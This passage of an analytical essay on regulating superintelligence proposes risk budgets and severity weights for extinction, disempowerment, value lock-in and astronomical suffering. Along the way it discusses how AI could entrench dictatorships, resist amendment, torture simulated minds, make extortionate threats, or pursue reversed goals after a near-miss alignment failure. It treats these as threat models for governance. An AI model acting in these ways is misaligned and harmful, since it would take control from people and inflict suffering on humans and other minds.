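Excluding missed improvements would avoid the absurd result that a happy world breaks the limit. Greaves's optional rule of counting only events is one way to do this. Never founding a self-sufficient settlement on another planet is not an event, so it would not count, though something that made settlement much less likely still could. Similarly, a country that never gets round to giving digital minds rights has missed an improvement, whereas a treaty that AI systems enforce against ever granting those rights is an event.

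This distinction fails when doing nothing also has permanent effects. If governments never agree on who may own other star systems, the first companies to arrive may take and keep them, an outcome as permanent as one set by treaty. Comparing the future with the baseline handles this case better. If superintelligence makes rapid settlement possible and a ban would have prevented it, the permit contributes to the loss, regardless of who failed to act.

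The most defensible list therefore includes only losses that are more likely under the permit than under the ban and that people could not realistically repair. A low minimum loss would exclude trivial matters such as calendars. Futures that are disappointing but still open to change would not count. Someone persuaded by *No Easy Eutopia* will object that this list ignores most of the value at stake. But a ban cannot supply that value by itself, although a temporary one could give people time to think before they make permanent decisions. The budget can protect people's ability to improve the future without counting against a project every improvement they might fail to make.

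### Could anyone recognise permanence?

All of this assumes that a regulator can tell permanent losses from temporary ones. In a case that Greaves calls "Secret lock-in", a totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world and makes life grim for nearly everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But powerful AI has already made the dictatorship permanent, and only the regime's inner circle knows. People might rationally go on hoping to overthrow it for as long as humanity exists.

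People would learn only slowly whether the regime is permanent. Suppose they begin by thinking it equally likely that the regime is permanent or that it has a 3% chance of falling each year. If it is still in power after 30 years, they should put the probability that it is permanent at about 71%, and after a century at about 95%. Rulers could also fake signs of weakness to keep hope alive.

Permanence may therefore be easier to recognise before a takeover than afterwards, when the regime controls the evidence. Inspectors can look for the mechanisms that Finnveden and colleagues describe. They can check whether an AI system has orders to resist amendments, whether anyone plans to keep its original version as a final judge, and whether any court, electorate or foreign power could still overrule it. They might miss a hidden instruction, but they would be searching while they could still refuse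 a permit.

A group could make its power permanent in stages, so inspectors should not expect to find a finished plan for eternal rule. *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which a short period of entrenched power turns into a longer one. Finnveden and colleagues explain how this could work. A dominant group might first secure itself for a few decades, then use that time to develop technology that would protect it for several hundred years. There might never be a single date on which its power became permanent. A budget that counted only regimes expected to last at least fifty years would miss this one at the start, so the regulator has to estimate the chance that temporary control will last longer.

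Such an estimate could be reasonable and still turn out wrong. If the dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown did fall, Greaves would be willing to call the takeover an existential catastrophe and the overthrow a eucatastrophe.

Greaves also identifies a problem that could affect permit renewals. Suppose a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and everyone has known this ever since. Someone who assesses the takeover in 2023, using all the evidence available then, will find no further loss of expected value because they already expect the loss. One answer is to use the probabilities from before the takeover. For the same reason, a regulator should not reset the baseline at each renewal. If values were locked in under the first permit, a new baseline would include them, and the second permit would appear to add no risk.

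## Does astronomical suffering need its own limit?

A society could keep its people alive, its elections free and its laws open to amendment, and still fill its data centres with minds in agony. A risk budget that covered only extinction, loss of human power and lock-in would not count this suffering. Astronomical suffering could be worse than extinction, and some of the people who worry about it most think extinction would matter little by comparison. If a regulator added it to a weighted sum, the resulting rule might favour human extinction as a way to prevent it.

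### How much suffering is astronomical?

Definitions of suffering risks, or s-risks, differ in how much suffering they require. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, 2016) defines them as risks of events that cause suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", meaning amounts that are large compared with the future suffering we should expect and could influence. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) requires severe suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) requires several orders of magnitude more suffering than exists now. Factory farming does not meet Baumann's standard, although farmers slaughtered about 68 billion animals in 2012.

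Whether added suffering counts as astronomical can depend on whether we compare it with past suffering or expected future suffering. Suppose we expect 10³⁰ miserable lives in the future, and a project would add another 10²⁵. The addition would far exceed everything humanity has suffered, so Sotala and Gloor would probably count it. But it would raise the expected total by only a thousandth of a percent, so it might not be significant in Althaus and Gloor's sense. A regulator needs a fixed standard of comparison, because expected future suffering changes with every new forecast.

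A fixed yardstick has a drawback too. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a billion of them were wretched, there would be 10¹⁶ wretched minds, nearly 100,000 times the number of humans who have ever lived. A civilisation that large would almost certainly exceed the limit, however happy most of its members were. Althaus and Gloor accept this, and say that adding 10²⁵ unhappy beings to a future with 10³⁵ happy ones would be an s-risk but not an existential risk.

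Sotala and Gloor distinguish three grades:

- an astronomical suffering outcome, in which a fraction of the population suffers terribly, and the population is so large that this outweighs all the suffering in Earth's history;
- a net suffering outcome, in which at some point more people have mostly miserable lives than mostly happy ones;
- a pan-generational net suffering outcome, in which miserable lives outnumber happy ones among everyone who will ever live.

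### Suffering as a by-product

Factory farmers don't want animals to suffer, but the cheapest way to produce meat makes animals miserable. Baumann calls this kind of suffering incidental and thinks future technology could produce it on a much larger scale. Pain evolved because it steers animals away from harm, which suggests that it is an efficient way to control behaviour. A superintelligence that needed billions of worker robots might give them something like pain for the same reason.

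A superintelligence might not give its workers pleasure as well as suffering. Sotala and Gloor draw on a psychological theory that negative emotions trigger specific responses, such as running away, while positive emotions encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships. A superintelligence that wanted obedient workers, and already supplied everything they needed for their tasks, would have more reason to make them feel fear than joy.

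Research could have similar effects. An AI might simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, put them through ordeals to study human psychology, and then delete them. Nick Bostrom calls this mind crime. The AI might also re-run the evolution of life on Earth, including its hunger and disease, to estimate how common intelligent life is. Entertainment could also cause suffering. Players of today's video games kill thousands of computer-controlled opponents, which feel nothing. If future characters could feel, a single popular game might harm far more of them than it has players.

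Even a well-meaning AI might accept astronomical suffering. Bostrom once estimated that every second of delay in settling space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. Sotala and Gloor point out that an AI trying to maximise happiness minus suffering might take this estimate literally and send out robots that suffer, if designing painless ones would take longer.

### Cruelty, threats and the spread of wild nature

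Some people would cause suffering on purpose, out of sadism, hatred or a desire for revenge. The obvious danger is a cruel dictator, but giving everyone complete freedom could also be dangerous. Sotala and Gloor imagine that the makers of the first superintelligence give every living person a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. Some of the eight billion owners would be sadists, and they could create as many victims as they liked.

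A threat can cause suffering without any sadism. If one AI system wants concessions from another that cares about suffering, it can create minds and torture them until the other gives in. This only works if the other system cares, so compassion makes a system a better target. Sotala and Gloor therefore warn against giving an AI a simple backup goal of reducing suffering, because rival systems would then have a reason to cause more of it.

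People could also spread kinds of suffering that already exist. Most sentient beings on Earth are wild animals, and many of them starve, fall ill or are eaten. Settlers who made other planets habitable and stocked them with wildlife would reproduce this suffering many times over. Baumann classes such suffering as incidental, since the settlers would only want forests and meadows. He reserves "natural" for suffering that arises without a powerful agent, for example on planets with wildlife of their own. He finds that less worrying because we have seen no sign of alien life. In a risk budget, suffering on those planets belongs to the baseline, and only suffering whose spread a permit made possible would count against the limit.

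### Could a near miss be worse than a failure?

Developers might give an AI most human values but get one detail badly wrong. The summary of an essay on Brian Tomasik's website, Reducing Suffering, warns that some of these "near miss" scenarios could cause astronomical suffering. An AI with almost human goals would try to fill the universe with minds, which an AI with completely alien goals would have no particular reason to do. A mistake about how those minds should live would affect all of them.

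Sotala and Gloor describe how such a mistake could arise. An AI that learned values from the historical record might give too much weight to old ones. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they thought it might cause "lascivious" dreams, which they considered worse than the pain. A simpler mistake would be a reversed sign. A system with an accurate description, V, of human values needs only a small change to maximise −V, and would then pursue whatever humans most want to avoid.

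If near misses are that dangerous, better alignment could at first increase the risk of vast suffering. The figures here are invented:

| Result | Chance of vast suffering, given the result | Crude method | Better method | Excellent method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete failure | 1% | 60% | 20% | 5% |
| Near miss | 10% | 2% | 12% | 1% |
| Success | 0.1% | 38% | 68% | 94% |
| **Overall chance of vast suffering** | | **0.84%** | **1.47%** | **0.24%** |

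The better method cuts complete failures by two thirds but nearly doubles the chance of vast suffering, because many of the failures it prevents become near misses. The excellent method turns most of these near misses into successes, and the chance of vast suffering falls below its original level.

Nobody knows whether real systems would follow this pattern. Most small errors would probably make the future duller or less free without making it agonising. A complete failure could also cause suffering, since an indifferent AI might still use workers that suffer. Sotala and Gloor expect alignment research to reduce the risk overall, because most people don't want such outcomes. But a regulator can't assume that a design with a lower risk of takeover also has a lower risk of vast suffering, so it needs a separate estimate.

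Engineers could take precautions specifically against near misses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has proposed never giving an AI a full description of human values. If the sign of its goal were reversed, the AI would then lack the information to find anything worse than death. Sotala and Gloor also suggest a modest fallback goal that takes over if the main one fails certain safety checks.

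These precautions would not help if the AI learned our values correctly but those values were wrong. *The moral blind spot in AI governance*, a post announcing a paper of the same name, argues that aligning powerful systems with society's present values could lock in our "present moral blind spots". Most people today tolerate factory farming, and an AI that shared their attitude might treat digital workers the way factory farms treat animals.

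### Whose suffering would count?

Baumann divides s-risks into those that affect humans, animals and artificial minds, and most of his examples concern the last two. The size of the risk therefore depends heavily on whether software can suffer. In an earlier introduction to s-risks, he wrote that we have no reliable way to detect sentience, especially in systems very unlike a human brain (Baumann, 2017). He also noted that many philosophers and scientists failed for thousands of years to recognise it in animals.

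If very simple programs can suffer, an AI that didn't care about suffering might create huge numbers of victims without noticing. If suffering requires something more specific, such as a particular kind of model of oneself, it would be rarer and might be easier for designers to avoid. Suppose two forecasters agree on a 5% chance that the future economy will run on vast numbers of harshly treated digital workers. One thinks it 80% likely that such workers could suffer, and the other 10%, so their estimates of the risk from this source are 4% and 0.5%. Having more workers doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because if software can't feel anything, none of them suffer.

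The evidence of sentience is much better for animals than for digital minds. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded that we should regard at least all vertebrates as capable of pain. A regulator could therefore publish separate figures for humans, animals and digital minds, and state the chance of digital sentience it assumed for the last one. Refusing to count digital minds until someone proves that they feel would probably leave out most of the possible victims. The same doubt applies to the benefits of superintelligence. If software can't suffer, it probably can't be happy either, and creating vast numbers of digital minds would then not benefit them.

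### Worse than extinction, but how likely?

Many people think some lives are worse than death. Sotala and Gloor cite a survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom said that being incontinent, depending on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed would be worse than death. The patients had not necessarily experienced these conditions, and people often cope better than they expect. Sotala and Gloor also mention slum-dwellers in Calcutta who were more satisfied with their lives than an outsider might guess. But it is hard to see how anyone could adapt to a life designed to be unbearable. If a single life can be worse than death, a world made up mostly of such lives would be worse than an empty one.

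Researchers disagree about how likely such a world is. Sotala and Gloor consider s-risks about as probable as extinction, while 80,000 Hours' *S-risks* guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction itself. Neither gives a percentage. 80,000 Hours adds that the answer depends largely on how s-risks are defined, since it thinks future suffering could very well exceed all the suffering in Earth's history simply because there may be so many more individuals. It also warns that the likelihood is hard to know because fewer than 50 people in the world work explicitly on s-risks.

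An s-risk can occur even in a future with far more happiness than suffering. In Althaus and Gloor's example, a future with 10³⁵ happy beings and 10²⁵ unhappy ones counts as an s-risk that has occurred, although happy beings outnumber unhappy ones by ten billion to one. Some notable effective altruists told Althaus and Gloor privately that they expected a million times more happiness than suffering in the future. Althaus and Gloor think this is far too optimistic. But the figure is a ratio, not a probability, so even if it were right, we couldn't infer from it whether an s-risk will occur.

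There are reasons to expect the worst outcomes to be rare. Almost everyone prefers happiness to misery, and people who cause suffering are often "not evil, just lazy", a phrase Sotala and Gloor quote. They may stop once a painless method becomes cheaper, as they might stop farming animals if lab-grown meat cost less. Carl Shulman has argued that if future civilisations devote slightly more resources to intense pleasure than to intense pain, the pleasure could outweigh everything else. His argument makes net suffering less likely but not astronomical suffering, because the pain would still exist.

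On the other side, Baumann argues that vast suffering could come about in many unrelated ways, so the total risk may be substantial even if each scenario is improbable. Ten independent routes with a 0.1% chance each would give a total of about 1%. But the routes he and others describe are not independent, because nearly all of them require large-scale settlement of space or sentient software. If either is impossible, so are many of the routes. His argument from precedent is stronger, since factory farming already combines new technology, economic pressure and victims whom few people care about.

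### When extinction would improve the score

Classical utilitarians give happiness and suffering equal weight. For them, 10²⁰ happy lives offset 10²⁰ miserable ones, and a future with a few miserable lives among many happy ones can be excellent. They would avoid astronomical suffering if they could, but might accept it in exchange for much more happiness. Pan-generational net suffering is the only grade they would reject in all circumstances.

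People with suffering-focused views give more weight to suffering, for several reasons. Prioritarians think it matters more to help those who are worst off. People with person-affecting views see no duty to create additional happy people. Some believe that no amount of pleasure elsewhere can make up for torture. Others, drawing on Epicurus or Buddhism, regard happiness as nothing more than the absence of suffering, so they think adding a happy being to an empty planet makes it no better.

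Althaus and Gloor express the disagreement as an exchange rate, the amount of happiness needed to outweigh a given amount of suffering. Let H be the expected future happiness, S the expected future suffering, and k the exchange rate. The future is worth H − kS, so survival is better than extinction only if H/S is greater than k. Suppose we expect 100 times as much happiness as suffering. For every unit of suffering, the future is worth 99 units if k is 1, but −900 if k is 1,000, which makes extinction look better than survival.

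This is a problem for a budget that adds all the risks together. Suppose engineers fit a superintelligence with a device that kills every human and shuts the system down at the first sign of a malfunction. The device raises the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 3% but lowers the risk of vast suffering from 0.05% to 0.01%. Someone who gives extinction no weight would have to score the new design as five times safer. A very large weight on suffering could also make the new design score as safer, even if extinction keeps a weight of 1.

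### Reasons to protect survival anyway

Most people with suffering-focused views have reasons to oppose such a device. Killing people against their will wrongs them, whatever one thinks about people who don't exist yet. Knutsson (2025) takes this position in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*. He sees nothing bad about a lifeless planet and does not regard extinction as a separate moral concern, but he would treat involuntary extinction like any other mass death.

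Knutsson still thinks that measures to prevent extinction or create a good future should generally not increase the risk of severe suffering on a large scale. He argues from the ethics of imposing risks on others. It may be right to drive a little dangerously to get an injured person to hospital, but not to endanger pedestrians just to make a passenger's pleasure more intense. He thinks settling space to create more happy lives is like the second case, because the people who might suffer have not consented and would not be the ones who benefit.

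Applied strictly, Knutsson's principle would rule out too much, because almost anything that helps humanity survive, including a vaccine, also makes it slightly more likely that humanity will one day cause vast suffering. His word "generally" allows some exceptions, and he suggests measures that should reduce the risks of both extinction and vast suffering, such as preventing great wars. A limit that allows a small risk would keep the protection he wants without ruling out efforts to help humanity survive.

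Cooperation is another reason for restraint. People who want humanity to flourish vastly outnumber those who would welcome its end. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of astronomical future suffering*, thinks settling space would probably increase total suffering, but he recommends making a spacefaring future better rather than opposing other people's hopes for it. Althaus and Gloor also want people who focus on suffering to compromise with those who want a great future. Both sides could benefit. The Center for Reducing Suffering points out that almost everyone thinks we should avoid involuntary suffering if all else is equal. Baumann warns that trying to halt technology would lead to pointless fights with people who want its benefits, though he allows that slower progress could be part of a political compromise.

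### A limit that nobody can trade away

Separate limits would put such a compromise into the rules. Suppose the budget allows a 0.2% risk of extinction and a 0.1% risk of vast suffering, and a project must stay within both limits. The superintelligence without the killing device passes, with risks of 0.1% and 0.05%. The version with the device fails because its 3% risk of extinction is over the limit, however much the device reduces the risk of suffering. People who disagree about the exchange rate can accept this result, and the regulator never has to choose a value for k.

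The rule also blocks the opposite trade, in which a project meets a combined limit by making extinction very unlikely while leaving a large risk of torment. *On extinction risk over time and AI* describes an idea common in American AI companies, that they must build the technology first or China will try to rule the world with it. Under separate limits, a company with this view could not use a lower risk of that outcome to offset a higher risk of extinction.

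The limit still has to specify how much suffering counts. If it used Sotala and Gloor's lowest grade, a happy civilisation could count as a bad outcome because one mind in a billion was wretched. If it used net suffering, a future in which 49% of people were miserable would not count. Requiring both a minimum share of all minds, such as 1%, and a minimum number of victims would avoid both absurd results. Someone who thinks happiness can never outweigh torture would find this rule too lenient, since it ignores enormous numbers of victims in a large enough population. But it would still cover the worst futures, which a limit that counted only extinction would not.

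The limit should apply to the suffering that a permit adds to the baseline. Sotala and Gloor argue that superintelligence could prevent vast suffering as well as cause it, for example by stopping competing groups from creating miserable workers to keep up with one another. A ban on superintelligence would still leave some danger, since people might eventually build sentient software and settle space without it.

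### Would tiny probabilities decide everything?

Even a minute chance of vast suffering can outweigh every other consideration. A one-in-a-trillion chance of 10³⁰ miserable lives, for example, means an expected 10¹⁸ victims, more than 100 million times the present population of the Earth. A regulator who compared expected numbers of victims would have to worry more about this chance than about the certain death of everyone alive. Critics compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal reward is enough reason to believe in God.

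Baumann replies that the comparison doesn't apply, because the probability of an s-risk is not tiny. If he is right, a regulator should take the risk seriously for the same reason as any other. But without agreed estimates, he can't reassure someone who believes the probability is one in a trillion. Arguing from such a small probability also doesn't settle whether to refuse a permit, because someone could as easily demand one by citing a one-in-a-trillion chance that superintelligence would prevent vast suffering.

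A separate limit avoids the problem because it restricts only the probability that suffering exceeds a fixed threshold. Once a scenario is bad enough to count, making it a billion times larger doesn't change the result. With a limit of 0.1%, a one-in-a-trillion scenario is negligible no matter how many victims it has.

If the limit were tiny, tiny probabilities could still decide whether a system may be built. Nobody can show that an unprecedented event has less than a one-in-a-million chance of happening, particularly when, as Baumann says, the scenarios described so far may be only a small fraction of the possible ones. A limit that low would therefore amount to a permanent ban. The regulator would do better to choose a figure that forecasters can defend and add engineering requirements that don't depend on a forecast. For example, developers could have to show that reversing the sign of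 a system's goal would not make it seek suffering, that the system does not run simulations so detailed that they might be sentient, and that it neither makes threats nor gives in to them.

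## How can outcomes of unequal badness be weighted?

A budget that adds several outcomes together needs weights for how bad each one is compared with the others. Simply adding the probabilities gives every outcome the same weight, so a world permanently stuck with mediocre values would count for as much as the death of everyone.

### Deriving the weight

Let V_S be the value of the future if the project succeeds, V_X its value if humanity goes extinct, and V_O its value under some other bad outcome. The severity weight of that outcome is

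w = (V_S − V_O) / (V_S − V_X).

An outcome's weight is the loss from getting it instead of success, divided by the loss from getting extinction instead of success. If success is worth 100 and extinction 0, a future worth 20 has a weight of 0.8, extinction has a weight of 1, and a future worth −1,900 has a weight of 20.

With these weights, the sum in a combined limit measures expected loss. If no two of the bad outcomes can happen together and anything else counts as success, an outcome with probability p lowers the project's expected value by p × (V_S − V_O). Adding up these losses and dividing by V_S − V_X gives the weighted sum, w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …. A project with a weighted sum of 1% has the same expected value as a gamble with a 1% chance of extinction and a 99% chance of success.

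The formula uses only differences between values, so it doesn't require deciding which future has a value of exactly zero. Adding 1,000 to every value in the example leaves the weights unchanged. Greaves makes the same point about her own measure, which treats the value of humanity's future as a difference.

What counts as success matters much more. The table changes only the value of success, keeping extinction at 0 and the two other futures at 20 and −1,900.

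| Value of success | Weight of a future worth 20 | Weight of a future worth −1,900 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.998 | 1.19 |

The higher someone's hopes for superintelligence, the closer all the weights come to 1, because every bad outcome then means missing roughly the same enormous benefit. Someone with very high hopes might give comfortable captivity and mass torture nearly the same weight. A regulator can avoid this by defining success modestly, for example as a free and prosperous society that can still correct its mistakes.

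A weight also implies which gambles a person would accept. Giving disempowerment a weight of 0.8 means being indifferent between certain disempowerment and a gamble with an 80% chance of extinction and a 20% chance of success. Anyone who would refuse that gamble thinks the weight should be lower. For outcomes worse than extinction, extinction becomes the certain option. A weight of 20 on vast suffering means being indifferent between certain extinction and a gamble with a 5% chance of vast suffering and a 95% chance of success, since 5% is one twentieth. Health economists use choices like these, called standard gambles, to measure how bad illnesses are.

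Each weight is an average over milder and harsher versions of an outcome. Vast suffering might have a weight of 10 in 99 cases out of 100 and 1,010 in the remaining case. The average is 20, and about half of it comes from that one case. Engineers who made the worst version less likely would lower the weight even if nobody's moral views changed.

### What if extinction is not bad?

The formula divides by the loss from extinction, so it fails for people who see no such loss. If they value extinction and success equally, the denominator is zero and the weights are undefined. If they value extinction more than success, the weights change sign. For example, with success at 100 and extinction at 110, a disempowerment worth 20 has a weight of −8, so a project could improve its score by making disempowerment more likely.

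These views are not rare. In the surveys by Coleman and colleagues, about a third of people did not say that extinction would be bad. Some philosophers have similar doubts. One essay in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) describes how its author, once a classical utilitarian, stopped thinking that a world without sentient beings would be tragic. Roger Crisp borrows a thought experiment from C. I. Lewis, in which you judge an outcome by imagining living through all the experiences in it. Crisp would not eagerly accept an offer from God to live through every pain and pleasure that will ever occur if extinction is avoided.

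A small denominator causes problems even when it isn't zero. If someone values success at 100, extinction at 99 and disempowerment at 20, disempowerment gets a weight of 80. A 1% limit would then allow only a 0.0125% chance of disempowerment. This person need not fear disempowerment more than anyone else does. The weight is high only because the unit of measurement, the loss from extinction, is so small.

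One remedy is to count the killing itself as part of what makes extinction bad. Greaves uses a painless extinction to measure the value of humanity's future, but the extinction a regulator wants to prevent would kill eight billion people against their will. Most people who don't consider an empty planet bad would still condemn those killings, so they can accept a positive denominator.

Another remedy is to change the unit. Greaves says that people who don't think extinction is very bad will need a different benchmark, and that the right one probably depends on their reasons. If they object that humans harm animals, for example, the benchmark could be the intrinsic value of the human lives lost, leaving out the effects on animals. A regulator could also give disempowerment a weight of 1 and measure other outcomes against it. If someone had previously given disempowerment 0.8, every weight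 would rise by a quarter and the limit would rise from 1% to 1.25%, so every project would pass or fail as before. Someone indifferent to extinction could use the same scale and give extinction a weight of zero.

Neither remedy helps if an outcome is infinitely bad. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) sets out an argument that some depth of suffering "cannot be compensated for by any measure of well-being". One of its main premises is, roughly, that no number of slightly miserable lives could be worse than a large enough population in agony. Anyone who accepts the argument can't assign a finite weight to the deepest suffering. With an infinite weight, even the smallest chance of it would exceed every combined limit.

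### A worked example

The next table applies the formula to an invented project. Each future belongs in only one row. A future with vast suffering goes in the last row, whatever else happens in it.

| Outcome | Probability | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.20% | 1 | 0.20% |
| Permanent disempowerment | 0.30% | 0.8 | 0.24% |
| Extreme power concentration | 0.30% | 0.6 | 0.18% |
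| Lock-in of flawed values | 0.40% | 0.3 | 0.12% |
| Vast suffering | 0.01% | 20 | 0.20% |
| **Total** | **1.21%** | | **0.94%** |

With a 1% limit, the choice of weights can change whether the project passes, even if the engineering and the forecasts stay the same. The project fails on the plain sum of 1.21% but passes on the weighted sum of 0.94%. If vast suffering has a weight of 100 instead of 20, its contribution rises to 1%, the weighted sum becomes 1.74%, and the project fails again.

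The other four outcomes contribute 0.74%, which leaves 0.26% for vast suffering. The project therefore passes only if the weight on suffering is 26 or less. I doubt that anyone could defend 20 against 30 by argument alone, yet the regulator's decision would depend on that choice. Forecasting errors matter just as much. At a weight of 20, the project would fail if the chance of vast suffering were above 0.013% instead of 0.01%, and no forecaster can measure such a small difference.

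The plain sum is stricter in this example, but not always. A project with a 0.9% chance of vast suffering and no other risk would pass a 1% limit under the plain sum, but would score 18% if vast suffering had a weight of 20.

### Where could the weights come from?

A moral theory can supply weights directly. Suppose a future has as many people as success would bring, but a share s of them suffer as intensely as the others are happy, and k is the number of happy lives needed to outweigh one miserable life. If everyone is happy under success and an empty world is worth nothing, this future has a weight of s(1 + k), where an empty world has a weight of 1. When half the people suffer, a classical utilitarian, for whom k is 1, gets a weight of 1, so this future is as bad as an empty world. Someone for whom k is 100 gets a weight of 50.5, and the calculation can't determine which value of k is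 right.

Experts could choose the weights instead. Koessler and colleagues note that how an organisation decides which risks to accept can reflect an ethical viewpoint that people rarely state openly. They regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds and mention public consultation as a way to involve citizens. Existing rules already give some harms more weight than others with the same number of victims. American oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits for vulnerable people in schools, hospitals and prisons.

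Knowing how likely a disaster is doesn't make someone an authority on how bad it would be. *Democratising Risk* argues that the moral assumptions behind a prominent approach to existential risk do not represent wider human preferences. It recommends deliberating democratically and studying catastrophe and extinction separately from the ethics of human existence. A regulator could follow this advice by having forecasters estimate the probabilities and a citizens' assembly set the weights. If the assembly finished before it saw any estimates, its members could not choose weights to get a particular project approved or rejected.

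### How bad do people think these outcomes are?

Surveys could inform such an assembly, but few include the right question. Schubert and colleagues came closest by asking participants in their experiments whether the step from no catastrophe to 80% of people dead is larger than the step from there to extinction. If the first step is larger, it covers more than half the distance to extinction, so the 80% catastrophe has a severity weight above 0.5. The weight is below 0.5 if the second step is larger.

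The table gives the share of participants whose answers imply a weight below 0.5. It includes only those who ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst. In the second version of the question, survivors go on to a very long and much happier future.

| Sample | Participants in the study | Original question | With a utopian future |
|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 1,251 | 23% | 77% |
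| American public | 855 | 19% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 196 | 37% | 77% |
| People devoted to reducing existential risk | 71 | 86% | 95% |

The formula predicts the shift between the last two columns. A utopia raises the value of both success and recovery from a catastrophe, so the temporary loss becomes a smaller share of the loss from extinction. Each participant saw only one version of the question, but the same person could have answered the two versions differently without being inconsistent.

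The effect of a simple reminder is harder to reconcile with stable weights. British participants were much more likely to find extinction uniquely bad when reminded that survivors could have a long future, and the same reminder raised the American share to 39%. Schubert and colleagues say that the original answers do not necessarily reflect people's considered views, since many people seem to overlook the long term until someone mentions it. Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. A regulator who used the unprompted answers might therefore be relying on judgments that left out the long term.

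The experiments included a utopia but no dystopia, so they can't be used to weight permanent disempowerment, dictatorship or lock-in. Coleman and colleagues didn't compare extinction with lesser catastrophes either, and they recommend this for future research. Their results also show why weights can't be worked out from people's political priorities. In a study with 568 participants, they taught a group of Americans to multiply the probability of a disaster by its size, but this did not change how highly the group ranked preventing extinction against healthcare, education and other goals. In another experiment, with 1,000 Americans, some participants first considered a threat to a city of one million. This lowered the median probability of extinction at which they would make preventing it society's top priority from 20% to 9.5%, but it did not affect their actual priorities.

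There is more evidence on how people weigh suffering against happiness. For *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Caviola, Althaus and colleagues asked 474 Americans about a world in which everyone feels either as if they were falling in love or as if they were being tortured. About half the participants were told that some people are in the first state and the rest in the second, and the others were told that each person alternates between the two. In both cases, participants said on average that about 75% of the people, or of the time, would have to be happy for the world to be better than nothing, a ratio of three to one.

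The ratio depended on how intense the feelings were. In a second study, with 356 Americans, participants wanted 72% of people to be happy when happiness and suffering were both extreme, and 65% when both were mild. When the happiness was mild and the suffering extreme, they wanted 82%. Caviola and colleagues caution that participants may have imagined torture as a stronger experience than falling in love. If so, a ratio of three to one need not mean that participants give suffering extra moral weight.

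Other ways of asking produce far higher numbers. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a pilot study by Caviola's group in which 172 people gave the ratio at which they would push a button to create a new world. Their average answer was about 100 to one. It also cites a survey of 99 people, about 45% of whom said no number of extra happy years could persuade them to accept one minute of extreme suffering. Both samples are small, and the Center campaigns for giving priority to suffering, but the difference between three and 100 is too large to ignore.

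Under the formula s(1 + k), a world in which everyone suffers has a weight of 4 if k is 3 and 101 if k is 100. The project in the worked example would score 0.78% with the first weight and 1.75% with the second, so whether it goes ahead could depend on how a survey question is worded. The button scenario may be the better model for a regulator, because issuing a permit could bring a terrible world into existence, whereas the 474 Americans only judged a world that already existed.

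How researchers average the answers can matter almost as much. If one person wants 50% of the population to be happy and another wants 99%, the average is 74.5%, or about three happy people for every one who isn't. If researchers convert each answer to a ratio first, they get 1 to 1 and 99 to 1, which average 50 to 1.

People's judgements can also have consequences that no regulator would want. In other experiments by Caviola and colleagues, participants preferred to add new suffering people to an already miserable world if this raised its average welfare. By that standard, an AI could make a world of agony less bad by creating more victims whose lives were slightly less painful. Prompting people to reflect strengthened their preference for populations with better total welfare. A reviewer in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022 population ethical* suggested testing whether preferences between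 two populations would change if a third option were added. If they did, the severity weights would depend on which other outcomes were on the list.

An informal survey used a question similar to the standard gamble for fates worse than death. Slate Star Codex's *Survey Results* (2016) reports how sure of going to heaven the blog's followers would have to be to prefer a world with both heaven and hell to one where death is the end. A person who needs a 95% chance of heaven gives hell a weight of 20 relative to oblivion, and one who needs 99% gives it a weight of 100. Of the 1,090 respondents, 320 demanded certainty, which no finite weight can represent. Another 69 would accept certain damnation, so they apparently thought hell no worse than oblivion.

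These respondents were not representative of the public, and they were told to consider only their own happiness. They also imagined hell differently. One commenter found some versions fairly entertaining and would have accepted a 60% chance of heaven if the alternative were one of those, but would have wanted near certainty of heaven if it were one of the worst. A survey on vast suffering would have the same problem unless it described the suffering in detail.

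Ratings of concern are even less suitable as weights. Travis M.'s *Study Report* describes an October 2025 survey that asked 403 Americans about 16 worries about AI. The top three were misinformation, scams and the use of AI for authoritarian control, while suffering by AI systems came last by a clear margin. He suggests that people may think such suffering improbable, or may not care about AI systems even if they can suffer. Only the second explanation concerns severity. If the first is correct, a regulator who multiplied these ratings by probabilities would count the improbability twice.

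### Ways to handle moral disagreement

People would still disagree about the weights even if the surveys were better. The next table gives three invented sets of weights for the project in the worked example. The first is for someone who cares mainly about people alive today, the second is the set already used, and the third gives more weight to suffering.

| Outcome | Probability | Present-focused | Middle | Suffering-focused |
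|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.20% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Permanent disempowerment | 0.30% | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extreme power concentration | 0.30% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Lock-in of flawed values | 0.40% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Vast suffering | 0.01% | 2 | 20 | 100 |
| **Weighted sum** | | **0.50%** | **0.94%** | **1.74%** |

A regulator could average the three sums, weighting each by the probability that its moral view is right. With probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, in the order of the columns, the average is 0.92% and the project passes. If all three views are equally likely, the average is 1.06% and the project fails.

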